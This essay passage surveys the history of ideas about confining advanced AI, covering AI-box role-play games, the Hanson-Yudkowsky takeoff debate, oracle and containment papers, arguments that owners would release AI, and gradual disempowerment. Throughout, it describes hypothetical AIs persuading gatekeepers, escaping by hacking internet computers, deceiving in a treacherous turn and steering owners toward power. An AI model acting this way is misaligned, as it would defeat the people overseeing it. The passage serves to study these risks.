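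Even a good institution has to withstand many attempts. One that gave in to one attempt in a hundred would have about a 63% chance of releasing the machine at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Sandberg also noted that the machine, like an oracle, might not need to be released, for instance if people outside ran a program it had written. He doubted that anyone could prove a system secure against a superintelligence. The prison comparison therefore shows that the games exaggerate the weakness of a well-designed box, but it doesn't show that such a box would hold. Sandberg wanted somebody to run the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote.

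### The gatekeeper's motives

Hal Finney, a reader on the same mailing list, was impressed by the 2002 results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been, asking "just why did they want to keep the AI in the box?" (Finney, 2002). He proposed that outsiders question each gatekeeper in public before the game, so everyone could see what the gatekeeper thought was at stake. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page.

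Finney was asking how strongly the gatekeeper was motivated to keep the AI in. Under the rules, every gatekeeper starts out with that motive and loses money by releasing the AI. A company that sells access to its model has the opposite incentive, because it earns nothing until it lets customers in. The ban on real-world payments makes sense in a test of pure persuasion, but it also excludes profit, the most ordinary reason an owner might have for opening the box. A game with a willing owner would end almost immediately and show nothing about persuasion. But because the rules assume an unwilling gatekeeper, the games can't show how likely an owner is to be willing, however many are played.

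The definition of winning also excludes much of deployment. The protocol mentions a gatekeeper who gives the AI an internet connection that is supposedly for input only but can send requests to any website. Yudkowsky thought a real AI could obviously use this to escape, but it does not count as a win because the gatekeeper has not decided to let the AI go. By that standard, a developer that gave its model a web browser would still be keeping it in the box. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a third-party judge could award the AI a win for such a "Trojan Horse", but the AI would still have to trick the gatekeeper into allowing it.

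Colin Hales (2002), writing on the mailing list, rejected the whole set-up. He argued that an AI could learn about people only by living in the world, so one that understood them well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. He compared a boxed AI to somebody learning the piano by correspondence, with no keyboard, fingers or ears. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected others to propose a sealed laboratory, or training the AI outside and boxing it afterwards. Language models have since weakened Hales's argument, because they learn a great deal about people from stored text, which developers could supply to a machine with no outside connection. Hales also thought that an AI should be out of the box from its first day, so that it could learn niceness through contact with people, and he saw no reason to play for Yudkowsky's $20. He could not have been a gatekeeper anyway,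 because Yudkowsky played only people who wanted a box.

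## Why early writers assumed an escape

The role-play tests began with a machine that was already locked up, so they cannot explain why people imagined it that way. There are six plausible explanations, and more than one can be true. Some explain why the danger began in a laboratory, and others explain why anyone there would have locked the machine in. Each can be tested against what people wrote at the time, which is better evidence than what they remembered later. The table lists the explanations from best to worst supported.

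| Rank | Explanation | What the record should contain if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writers expected a sudden takeoff inside one project | People who expected a slower, wider takeoff pictured AI in commerce |
| 2 | Sceptics proposed a box, and writers answered them | Boxes appear mostly in replies, and less in the writers' own main arguments |
| 3 | Nobody could yet buy general-purpose AI | Writers reasoned from facts that later products changed |
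| 4 | Computer security, biology or nanotechnology supplied the picture | Early texts draw on those fields |
| 5 | Some researchers wanted one careful project to gain a decisive lead with a confined AI, and kept quiet about it | They said so in private or informally, but not in papers |
| 6 | Fiction supplied the picture | Writers credit stories about confined machines |

### One project, before any product

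In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated "foom", their word for an AI improving itself extremely fast, in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Scott Alexander, who followed the debate at the time, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of blog readers watched it.

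Hanson opened on November 12 with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another. It might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to "burst out" and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, a laboratory that keeps its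 machine to itself will probably fall behind the ones that sell theirs.

Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because it could eventually do AI research. In *Hard Takeoff*, posted on December 2, he compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total earned grows linearly, as *y = mt*. If the owner reinvests it, growth is proportional to the total, so *dy/dt = my* and the total grows exponentially, as *e^(mt)*. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle out quickly or to run away. A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would need returns that diminished at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

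One reader objected that the equation contains no such dividing line, because *m* can take any value. If *m* is 0.1 per year, the machine's ability doubles about every seven years, and its owner can sell many versions along the way. If *m* is 100 per year, it doubles every two and a half days, and the owner has no time to launch anything. Yudkowsky agreed that no mathematics could numerically predict the course of a takeoff. He based his confidence on comparisons. For example, the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

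A fast takeoff could still happen across the whole economy at once, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that it would happen in one place, which he gave on December 3. As he understood Hanson, many specialised AIs, each at least as good as people in its own field, would have human owners and trade knowledge and skills, and the benefits would spread through the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that improvements would stay in the project that made them, because every project designed its system differently and AI programs could therefore barely trade what they had learned. For example, somebody writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of old games, but not what another program had learned from them.

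Yudkowsky warned that he might have misdescribed Hanson's view. But Hanson wrote the next day that he expected "worldwide rather than local jumps" in growth, unless new barriers to sharing information resembled those between humans and chimpanzees more than those in farming or industry.

The debate is the best evidence for any of the six explanations. Two people discussed the same question in the same weeks, when neither had a general-purpose AI to examine. The one who expected a local takeoff pictured the danger arising inside a single project, while the other pictured the machines being sold on the market. But this compares only two people, and the second, an economist, might have thought of markets whatever their view of takeoff.

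The explanation is also incomplete, because a takeoff inside one project becomes an escape only if the machine has aims its owners do not share. UberTool keeps its tools in-house and then uses them to take over whole industries, but its owners never lose control of the tools.

Yudkowsky did not always assume that the takeoff would come before a product, either. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI running on a thousand processors, which calculates that its next improvements will take fifty years. To go faster, it escapes by taking over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky also suggested a legal route, in which the AI finds an application with almost unlimited demand and funds its takeoff by using the income from customers to rent more computers.

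### Answering people who proposed a box

Early writers expected a takeoff, which explains why they pictured AI in a laboratory but not why they pictured it confined there. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that their opponents proposed the confinement. They recall answering that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting the world, for instance by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but that the AI then couldn't do anything useful, such as cure cancer.

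They then imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. To produce new technology through her, it would need her to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand. It would then be acting in the world through her, even if she never let it out and wasn't especially gullible.

Their book came out in 2025, so "fifteen years ago" in their account means about 2010. Texts from the time confirm that people were proposing boxes, and show that the argument was older. Vinge invented his prisoner in 1993 to answer Drexler's proposal to confine such minds. The 2002 dialogue opens with someone suggesting sealed hardware. In a post from the 2008 debate, Hanson wrote that if all projects took the danger of rebellious machines very seriously, they would isolate their creations, test their values and develop them slowly enough to keep track. He worried mainly about overconfident leaders.

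Yudkowsky's main argument, in his 2008 book chapter, also fits. He was free to choose any example there, and his central scenario involves an AI that is already online, with no box.

This explanation fits the writing up to 2008 well, but it fits the academic papers of 2010 to 2012 poorly, and those are the papers that deal most with boxes. Chalmers proposed his leakproof simulation himself, Yampolskiy tried to strengthen it, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended physical barriers for every oracle. They were working out how to confine a machine, rather than going along with someone who thought it would be easy.

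People also disagree about what the answer to the sceptics was. Yudkowsky and Soares say that readers often took them to mean that a clever AI could manipulate any gatekeeper, when their point was that any channel useful to people is also useful to the AI. Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher, remembered it differently in a discussion under *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a January 2018 forum post. In almost every informal discussion he could recall, people told newcomers who suggested a box that nobody can box an AI smarter than themselves, sometimes citing Yudkowsky's role-play tests as proof. Sotala believed that Yudkowsky had mostly made the same argument himself.

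The 2002 dialogue supports Sotala's recollection, since it is entirely about whether a machine could persuade its keeper. Yudkowsky may well have had the broader argument in mind too, but he chose to demonstrate the narrower one, and people remembered the demonstration.

### No product to observe

Before 2019 nobody could watch a company sell a general-purpose AI model, because none existed. Some people who thought about AI risk in those years now say that the later period of AI products surprised them. *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario* says its writer would once have expected less than a year between an AI that could pass for a person in conversation and a runaway takeoff, and admits that this was wrong. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls that a decade or two ago people commonly discussed a small team whose system would go from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks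 or perhaps months. Both accounts are recollections, though people have little reason to invent their own mistakes.

The 2008 debate offers better evidence, because part of Yudkowsky's case depended on what developers could obtain at the time. He observed, fairly for 2008, that a new AI program would have to do its own learning because nobody could buy what another program had learned and plug it in. Today a developer can download open weights and train them further, and distillation can transfer abilities even between models of different designs. Yudkowsky did say that the situation might change and that anyone who expected it to should make the case. He could not have used the same argument for a local takeoff in today's market.

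Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that had already worked in familiar cases. There was no AI industry to study, so he and Yudkowsky had to find cases elsewhere, and the ones they chose largely determined their answers. Hanson looked to farming and industry, where innovations had spread between competitors. Yudkowsky looked to the evolution of the human brain and to uranium, where adding a little more to a harmless pile can start a chain reaction.

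But people could imagine AI products before they saw any, as Hanson did. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records another case. That October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of their institute's plans: Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei asked them to suppose that Google, within 10 or 20 years, built a general system for vision and charged people to use it in planes and robots. He then asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting that system inside a friendly AI.

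Yudkowsky said he would, more or less, if the learning method was well understood. He then described a version that would worry him, in which Google's visual programs evolve in ways nobody understands and sometimes break out of their sandbox, and the company releases only a frozen copy to the public. He said he would be much more nervous about using the "original boiling soup" of programs. Amodei answered that this didn't sound like anything Google was likely to do, and Yudkowsky agreed that hardly any existing methods worked that way.

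Yudkowsky's example includes a product, but he still locates the danger in what the company has kept back. Imagining a product was evidently not enough to make it the focus. The lack of real products made both men's pictures harder to check, but it can't explain why the pictures differed, so it ranks below the first two explanations.

### Computer security and other fields

Yampolskiy's "confinement problem" came from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) wrote that somebody else's program could harm the customer running it by failing to work as advertised or by leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson set the first danger aside because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. The customer could at least use the wrong results as evidence in a claim for compensation, whereas a leak might leave no sign.

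He listed six ways a program could leak data. One was through the bill, because the program's owner has to receive a copy and the program could encode a little of the customer's data in the amount it charges. Forbidding the program to call on any other program would stop all six, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", since even reading a file or sharing a processor can carry a signal. For the bill, he proposed letting the customer work out the charge in advance from the seller's published terms, as companies do with purchase orders.

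In Lampson's examples, the customer's data leaks to the business that supplied the program. A writer who borrowed the whole situation would have thought about suppliers, customers and contracts. Lampson set aside the danger that a program doesn't do what its seller promised. That danger is also closer than the leak to what can go wrong with a deployed AI model.

Yampolskiy's version, which has a guard in place of the customer, came out in 2012, 19 years after Vinge's prisoner and ten years after Yudkowsky's dialogue. Researchers were already picturing an escape, and computer security gave them technical language to describe it.

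There is a stronger case that nanotechnology was an early influence. Drexler, its best-known advocate, had proposed sealed laboratories for developing it safely, and his similar proposal for AI was the one Vinge attacked. This connects the people but doesn't establish that one idea grew out of the other. By 2008, Yudkowsky was instead describing nanotechnology as the tool that an AI already online would use to gain physical power. Laboratories that contain dangerous microbes are an equally obvious parallel, but the similarity is only a reason to check whether writers on AI borrowed from them.

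### A confined AI for one careful project

The forum discussion in which Sotala took part is the main evidence for a hidden motive. Another participant claimed that everyone who had made a useful contribution on oracle AI knew that letting several organisations keep oracles for long would be a "world-ending failure". According to this participant, they were really asking whether someone who had the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world.

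Sotala answered that he could find no mention of this in the papers by Chalmers, by Yampolskiy, or by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, or in a later paper by Yampolskiy and two colleagues (2016). The other participant then said the claim covered Armstrong but not Yampolskiy, whose work they did not consider a useful advance. In this participant's view, the researchers it covered meant to gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly but could not say so in an academic journal. They would also not want the public to hear the idea, because it sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe". Sotala found this plausible and saw no point in searching for counterexamples.

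This is weak evidence. The post appeared about six years after the oracle paper, and the speaker was reporting what other people believed. Excluding Yampolskiy also removed the most obvious possible counterexample. If researchers kept the plan out of their papers, the papers would look the same as if no plan had existed, so they can't be used to test the claim.

Statements from the time support part of this explanation. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem of friendly AI, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He said he had never had much hope of taking safety results to some random project that was about to destroy the world. He thought a safe AI would have to come from people who had been careful from the beginning, though they need not work at MIRI.

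He had been open about this too. On December 3, 2008, he wrote on a blog that a worthwhile future would take "careful crafting of the first superintelligence". MIRI also posted its own summary of the 2013 conversation in January 2014.

Some early writers openly hoped for a single careful project, but in Yudkowsky's version the project would build an AI that wanted to help people and would not rely on confining it. A secret plan to use a confined AI could explain the oracle papers at most, and even that explanation relies on one person's word.

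### Fiction

Wiener used the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, Chalmers took his "red pills" from *The Matrix*, and Vinge was a novelist himself. These links to fiction don't prove that stories gave the writers the idea of an escape. Wiener's machines, unlike his genie, do not start out sealed in. In *The Matrix*, machines run the simulation and people are trapped inside it, which is the reverse of Chalmers's arrangement.

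Fiction also had many machines that didn't need to escape, such as the one in *Colossus* and HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) is closer to the AI-risk literature, because an AI in it manipulates people into removing the limits its makers imposed. Vinge's prisoner and Yudkowsky's boxed AI seem to resemble Gibson's machine, but each writer could have arrived at the idea independently by wondering what a clever captive would do.

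Stories may have made escape easier to imagine, but they made machines in service just as easy to imagine, so they don't explain why writers on AI risk preferred to picture a captive AI. This section discusses fiction last because its influence is unproven, though not ruled out.

### Illustration or forecast?

A defender of the early writers could argue that they never predicted an escape, and only used one to illustrate what a machine with the wrong aims might do. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes the takeover stories of Bostrom and Yudkowsky as "hypothetical example scenarios". Yudkowsky and Soares now tell people who want to box an AI that developers won't do it, and that it wouldn't work if they did. Someone who expects developers not to box an AI isn't really predicting that it will break out of a box.

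Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate supports this defence in one respect. After arguing that AIs would not trade skills in a shared economy, he supposed for the sake of argument that they would. People would still be in danger, he wrote, because AIs could sell improvements to one another but nobody could install them in a human brain. Humanity would be like a country that cannot adopt any new technology. This danger does not depend on an AI escaping from a laboratory, so escape was not essential to his case.

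But he did make forecasts in the same post, sorting possible futures into those his analysis allowed and those it did not. He allowed, as a less likely case, that researchers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He ruled out a future in which they kept improving it past the level of a very smart person without an intelligence explosion, as well as Hanson's economy of traded AIs. Those judgements leave little room for a long period in which companies sell better and better general-purpose models.

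The defence therefore answers the charge that Yudkowsky expected developers to confine their machines, but not the charge that he expected the decisive danger to arrive before a mature market in AI. It is less helpful to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom because they recommended oracles, and that advice is worth giving only if some developer might prefer a confined machine to one it could connect to everything.

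## Early arguments that AI would be released on purpose

An oracle AI protects people only while its owner wants nothing from it but answers to questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argued that owners would want more, under the heading "Oracles are likely to be released". Their paper, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks. They submitted it in April 2014, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and only two years after Yampolskiy had published his own strict protocol for confining an AI.

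### Why an owner might let it out

Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument is mostly about speed. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Market prices also reflect many kinds of knowledge, so a program that combines more of them should trade better. Traders therefore have reasons to make their programs both faster and more general. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected financial markets to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, with little opportunity for anyone to vet the decisions. A trader who read an oracle AI's answers before acting on them would lose out to one who let a program act on them immediately.

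Armed forces face similar pressure. The US military wanted to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person has to order each possibly lethal action, to "on the loop", where the person supervises and can step in. Some missile defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The survey generalised from these cases to any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need to act fast. If one side gives its machines more control, the other may have to do the same. Vinge had made a similar point about competition in 1993, but the survey also named the owners who would feel the pressure first.

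In his 2016 blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala answered critics who said that stories about AI risk need a long chain of events to go wrong. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes would be enough. An AI might become able to act on its own by escaping, its developers might release it voluntarily, or it might stay contained while people did whatever it advised. On escape, Sotala mostly referred readers to Chalmers and to the oracle paper. He gave much more space to release, starting from an assumption built into the rules of the role-play tests, that confinement works only if the AI's developers want to keep it confined.

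Sotala doubted that developers would keep AI confined, mainly because releasing it would be profitable. An AI in charge of a company could think faster, handle more information and avoid office politics, and competitors would have to follow. He expected this pressure to begin while AI systems were still narrow and to grow as they became more general. Large established companies might hold back because a malfunction could cost them so much, but their caution would give startups an opening. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch, but that did not stop other firms from trusting programs with enormous sums.

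Sotala also thought some people might release an AI on ethical grounds. A designer might come to see it as something like a child that deserved its freedom, even knowing that it could not suffer. Others might be confident, perhaps rightly, that an AI was safe to release because it seemed too weak to do harm or because they believed it shared human values. AI researchers in 2016 used no confinement, which Sotala considered reasonable for the systems they had, and many of those systems were connected directly to the internet. Finally, somebody who was dying or losing a war might free a dangerous AI out of desperation, because a small chance of rescue was better than near-certain death.

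Sotala developed the list in a book chapter, which he summarised in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). He added criminals and terrorists, and explained why release could be more dangerous than escape. An AI that escapes has to gather resources while avoiding capture, whereas one that its owners put in charge of a large corporation has that corporation's resources from the first day.

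According to the same post, most discussion of AGI risk still followed one scenario, in which a research group's AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. This supports the claim that early writers mostly pictured an escape, but Sotala was arguing for a wider view and so had some reason to overstate how narrow the existing view was.

His own view of release had gaps too. In his examples, the owner usually gives an AI authority over a business or a weapon. None involves a company that sells access to millions of strangers, each with a different use in mind. The survey mentioned researchers who wanted to develop AGI as open-source software, but listed this as a proposal for making AGI safe. It also noted that the owners of an AGI might use it for weapons or political takeovers, but focused instead on systems that behave harmfully even though their owners mean well.

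### Advice that nobody checks

An AI could also gain control without anyone releasing it. The survey's example is APACHE, a program that gives doctors medical advice. As doctors come to trust such a program, they may start to follow its recommendations automatically, and colleagues will find it harder to object. Eventually the program may, in effect, make the clinical decisions. Officials also have a motive to defer to machines, because many already follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame for mistakes, and following a machine's recommendation would protect them even better.

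The survey also described robots that detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where the robot points, the robot effectively chooses the targets already, and arming it would change little. Sotala's 2018 post described a similar hypothetical case at Google, where an AI that officially only advises on strategy steers the company into increasingly questionable actions that add to its power.

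People who follow an AI's advice keep control only if someone would notice the advice turning bad. Patients, for example, follow their doctors' advice but can change doctors if they notice a problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one AI recommendation in a hundred is harmful and that staff check one in fifty at random. Of every 5,000 recommendations, 50 would be harmful, and staff would on average catch one and act on the other 49. This could happen without the AI deceiving anyone, and confining the AI more securely would not prevent it.

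### A fault tree for catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined arguments of this kind in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to analyse accidents in nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, with the events that could cause it underneath. If an AND gate joins the events, all of them have to happen. If an OR gate joins them, one is enough. At the top of Barrett and Baum's tree, a superintelligence uses a decisive strategic advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions have to hold for that to happen:

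1. An AI that improves itself can become superintelligent.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) joined all six conditions with AND gates, so they calculated the chance of catastrophe by multiplying the six probabilities. On this model, perfect containment alone would prevent the catastrophe, because its chance of failing would be zero, making the product zero.

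Barrett and Baum use "containment" to mean more than sealing an AI in a computer. They define it as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, including limits on its self-improvement and other AIs that police it. They divide the failure of containment into the failure of limits on takeoff and the failure to contain the resulting superintelligence. Their text is ambiguous about whether one of these failures is enough to give the AI its advantage or both are needed. They join the two with "or" in one sentence, but in the next they write that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off "and" nobody contains it.

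If each of the two safeguards had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment as a whole would have a 75% chance of failing with an OR gate but only 25% with an AND gate. An AND gate makes better sense because an AI that never takes off cannot dominate the world as a superintelligence, and neither can a superintelligence that stays contained. The 2017 paper's definition of containment also implies that either safeguard would be enough if it worked.

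According to Barrett and Baum, containment of a superintelligence fails if its developers never used any or if the AI escapes, and either is enough on its own. They suggest that developers might go without containment because, for example, they are unable to build it, believe it would not work, or want the AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

That list of motives doesn't include profit, although the three reasons are only examples, so the model doesn't rule it out. Barrett and Baum left profit out even though the survey, which they knew well, included the commercial argument. They based much of their list of safety measures on the survey and thanked both Sotala and Yampolskiy for comments on a draft.

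The tree has categories for AIs created without containment and AIs that escape it, but no obvious place for an AI that a company first contains and later releases to customers. An analyst could broaden either category to include this case, but the paper attaches different remedies to them. Review boards could require a project to use containment, while confinement technology and policing by other AIs could make escape harder. When a company wants to release its AI, the review board is the relevant remedy, because better confinement technology would not stop the company from releasing it.

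In the 2017 paper, Baum and colleagues connected the chance of containment failing with a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel over the treacherous turn. Goertzel thought the necessary lies would quickly become too complicated for an AI still less clever than people. In the alternative, which the paper calls the "sordid stumble", the AI gives itself away before it learns to deceive. If Goertzel is right, developers can tell early which systems to contain, so containment is more likely to succeed.

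The paper adds that a poor liar might still succeed if people weren't trying hard to catch it. The two sides disagree about what developers can find out, and neither deals with a developer who sees a warning sign and launches the product anyway.

### When a better box stops helping

A small calculation shows how much the developers' choice matters. Let *r* be the chance that developers release an AI or never confine it, and let *e* be the chance that it escapes if they do confine it. The chance that the AI ends up unconfined is then

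*r* + (1 − *r*)*e*.

The numbers in the table are invented. In each row, researchers improve the box enough to cut the chance of escape from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Chance of release (*r*) | Chance unconfined with the old box | Chance unconfined with the better box | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The same technical success is worth more than nine times as much in the top row as in the bottom row. Anyone deciding whether to work on confinement therefore needs an estimate of *r*, and the role-play tests couldn't provide one.

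The table also assumes a single project. Sotala pointed out that a cautious group's success may have limited benefit if another group later releases its own AI. Suppose ten projects all have perfect boxes, but each has an independent 5% chance of releasing its AI anyway. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. Competition would probably make this worse, since one release puts pressure on the other nine to release theirs.

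Confinement still has uses. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed it, along with oracle AI, among the more promising proposals for the medium term. They had in mind a project that develops AGI unexpectedly, without having invested in security. Such a project might use cheap confinement software if it were already available, and its AI might still be limited enough for the software to contain it. But they worried that a team using basic confinement would think it had done its duty.

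The formula also treats release as a single event, but a company that intends to sell a model must first train and test it. The chance of escape matters throughout that period, even if the launch is certain. In the fault tree, an unconfined AI leads to catastrophe only if its goals are also unsafe and nothing deters it.

### A tool with nothing to escape from

Holden Karnofsky questioned the picture of a captive AI two years before Sotala and Yampolskiy submitted their survey. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was criticising the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts his argument that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

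Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then explains the result to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle, which he thought people usually imagined as an unfriendly AI "trapped in a box". He argued that a tool would not need a box because it would not want anything. He expected AGI to work as a tool by default, since practically all existing software could.

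Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be just as likely to ignore the institute's theories of friendly AI. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Karnofsky took deliberate release more seriously than most writers of the time, but he pictured a reckless programmer doing it, when it might equally be a company following normal industry practice.

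Some readers doubted that AI built as a tool, in Karnofsky's sense, would remain one. One listed driverless cars, trading programs and guided missiles as systems that gain speed and ability by acting without a person. Another noted that the technology for a tool AGI would also be enough to build an agent, and that people would want agents as much as ever. A third wrote a mock program that is asked for peace on earth and replies "press Enter for achieving peace". The user presses Enter, and two years later only crickets are left. The program fits Karnofsky's definition of a tool perfectly, because the user takes the action.

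Yudkowsky also replied in 2012, pointing out that most software acts without a person's approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, because getting a person's advice is usually more trouble than it is worth. He added that people often could not check a tool's answer. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, they would have to trust its prediction of how the protein would fold.

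Critics had also objected that even a tool would have to act in the world to collect data. Karnofsky suggested starting with a fixed set of data and giving the tool more freedom over time, by skipping particular steps of human review once it was clear that they worked as intended. Each change would be sensible engineering, but together they could turn the tool into an agent.

### Many systems instead of one

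The argument changed again around the time companies began to offer general-purpose models. In 1993, Vinge had attacked Drexler's plan to confine powerful minds. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether there would be a single powerful mind to confine. He observed that studies of superintelligence typically assumed a rational agent with its own goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking of AI as a large collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task. Some would help with AI research, so progress could speed up across a whole industry without any single program rewriting itself in secret.

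On Drexler's account, AI is in use from the beginning, and there is no single confined system that might escape. The objection to Karnofsky applies here too. If customers want something that combines many services and acts for them, somebody will try to sell it. Drexler gave good reasons to think that very advanced abilities do not require a single agent, but someone could still build one.

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described two ways the ordinary use of AI could go wrong. The first arises because AI is easier to train on goals that people can measure. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true. As institutions rely more on such systems, their measurements improve while what people actually care about deteriorates, and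 people gradually lose the ability to correct course. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while this serves them, as in the treacherous turn, but they are already in use throughout the economy. Many could then fail together during a crisis such as a war.

Hanson, who in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky had expected AI to develop through trade, was not convinced by Christiano's essay. Economists have long studied what happens when people hire agents who know more than they do, and he saw nothing in that research to suggest that cleverer agents bring disaster. This is a fair challenge to the first half of the essay, because companies have always had to cope with staff who chase the wrong target. But the agents in that research are mostly human, so an employer can usually replace them and a court can punish them. Whether the comparison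 holds for AI depends on how far people could still replace or punish AI systems.

In a 2021 essay on what he called multipolar failure, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an economy in which no particular system is to blame. Companies adopt AI tools that help managers, then tools that replace them, and those that automate fastest outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and breathable air. If one company refused to take part, another would take its place, so Critch thought it more useful to study the process than any individual agent. Sotala's 2018 chapter had already discussed a gradual shift of control to AI systems that trade with one another, and a race between businesses or states to reduce human control.

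Christiano disagreed with Critch about how much of the danger would remain if each AI tried to help its owner. He argued that such systems would presumably warn their owners and help them make agreements, and that few shareholders would want an outcome that killed them. Critch answered that helpful systems are not enough if the people they serve cannot stop competing. The disagreement depends partly on an empirical question, whether better advice makes it easier for rivals to cooperate or mainly helps each of them compete.

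### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the most general version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can take over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs, even if no AI ever seizes power or disobeys an order. These institutions can also weaken one another's protections for people. For example, a largely automated industry could use its wealth to get laws passed that make automation easier. Eventually people might have too little influence to reverse the change.

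The 2014 survey had listed a shorter version of this argument first among its reasons for thinking AGI dangerous. It argued that as people relied more on AGIs, the systems would make more of the decisions and become harder to replace, even if they stopped being subservient. A sudden takeoff was its second reason. Gradual loss of control was already part of the early literature, although Kulveit and colleagues explained much more fully why institutions might stop serving people.

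The historical evidence includes states funded by oil. A government that gets its money from oil needs less from its citizens, and such governments have often been less accountable to them. Norway is a counterexample, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its case suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens, at least for some decades and in a country whose government still needs people to run it.

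Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most no longer work, yet they vote, own property and receive a large share of public spending. People might keep their place in an automated economy in the same way, through ownership and legal rights. A defender could reply that younger people protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves, and that in a fully automated economy nobody whose work the state still needed would share the interests of people without work. Owners of AI companies might also keep their wealth while everyone else lost influence, which would be a disaster for most people but not the loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

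## What researchers and companies chose to work on

People can lose influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if every AI stays where its owner put it. If the early escape stories left researchers badly prepared for such dangers, they could have done so by drawing people into designing better containment, by making containment look so hopeless that people worked on the AI's goals instead, or by distracting researchers from the harm AI does in ordinary use.

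### Few people worked on boxes

Fifteen years after Yudkowsky's first role-play tests, hardly anyone had worked on how to build a box for an AI. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote that "essentially no work has been done" on stopping an advanced AI from tampering with data or hacking its way onto the internet. They saw more progress on stopping an AI from manipulating its operators, and credited it to Yampolskiy's own proposals for limiting what the AI can tell the operators.

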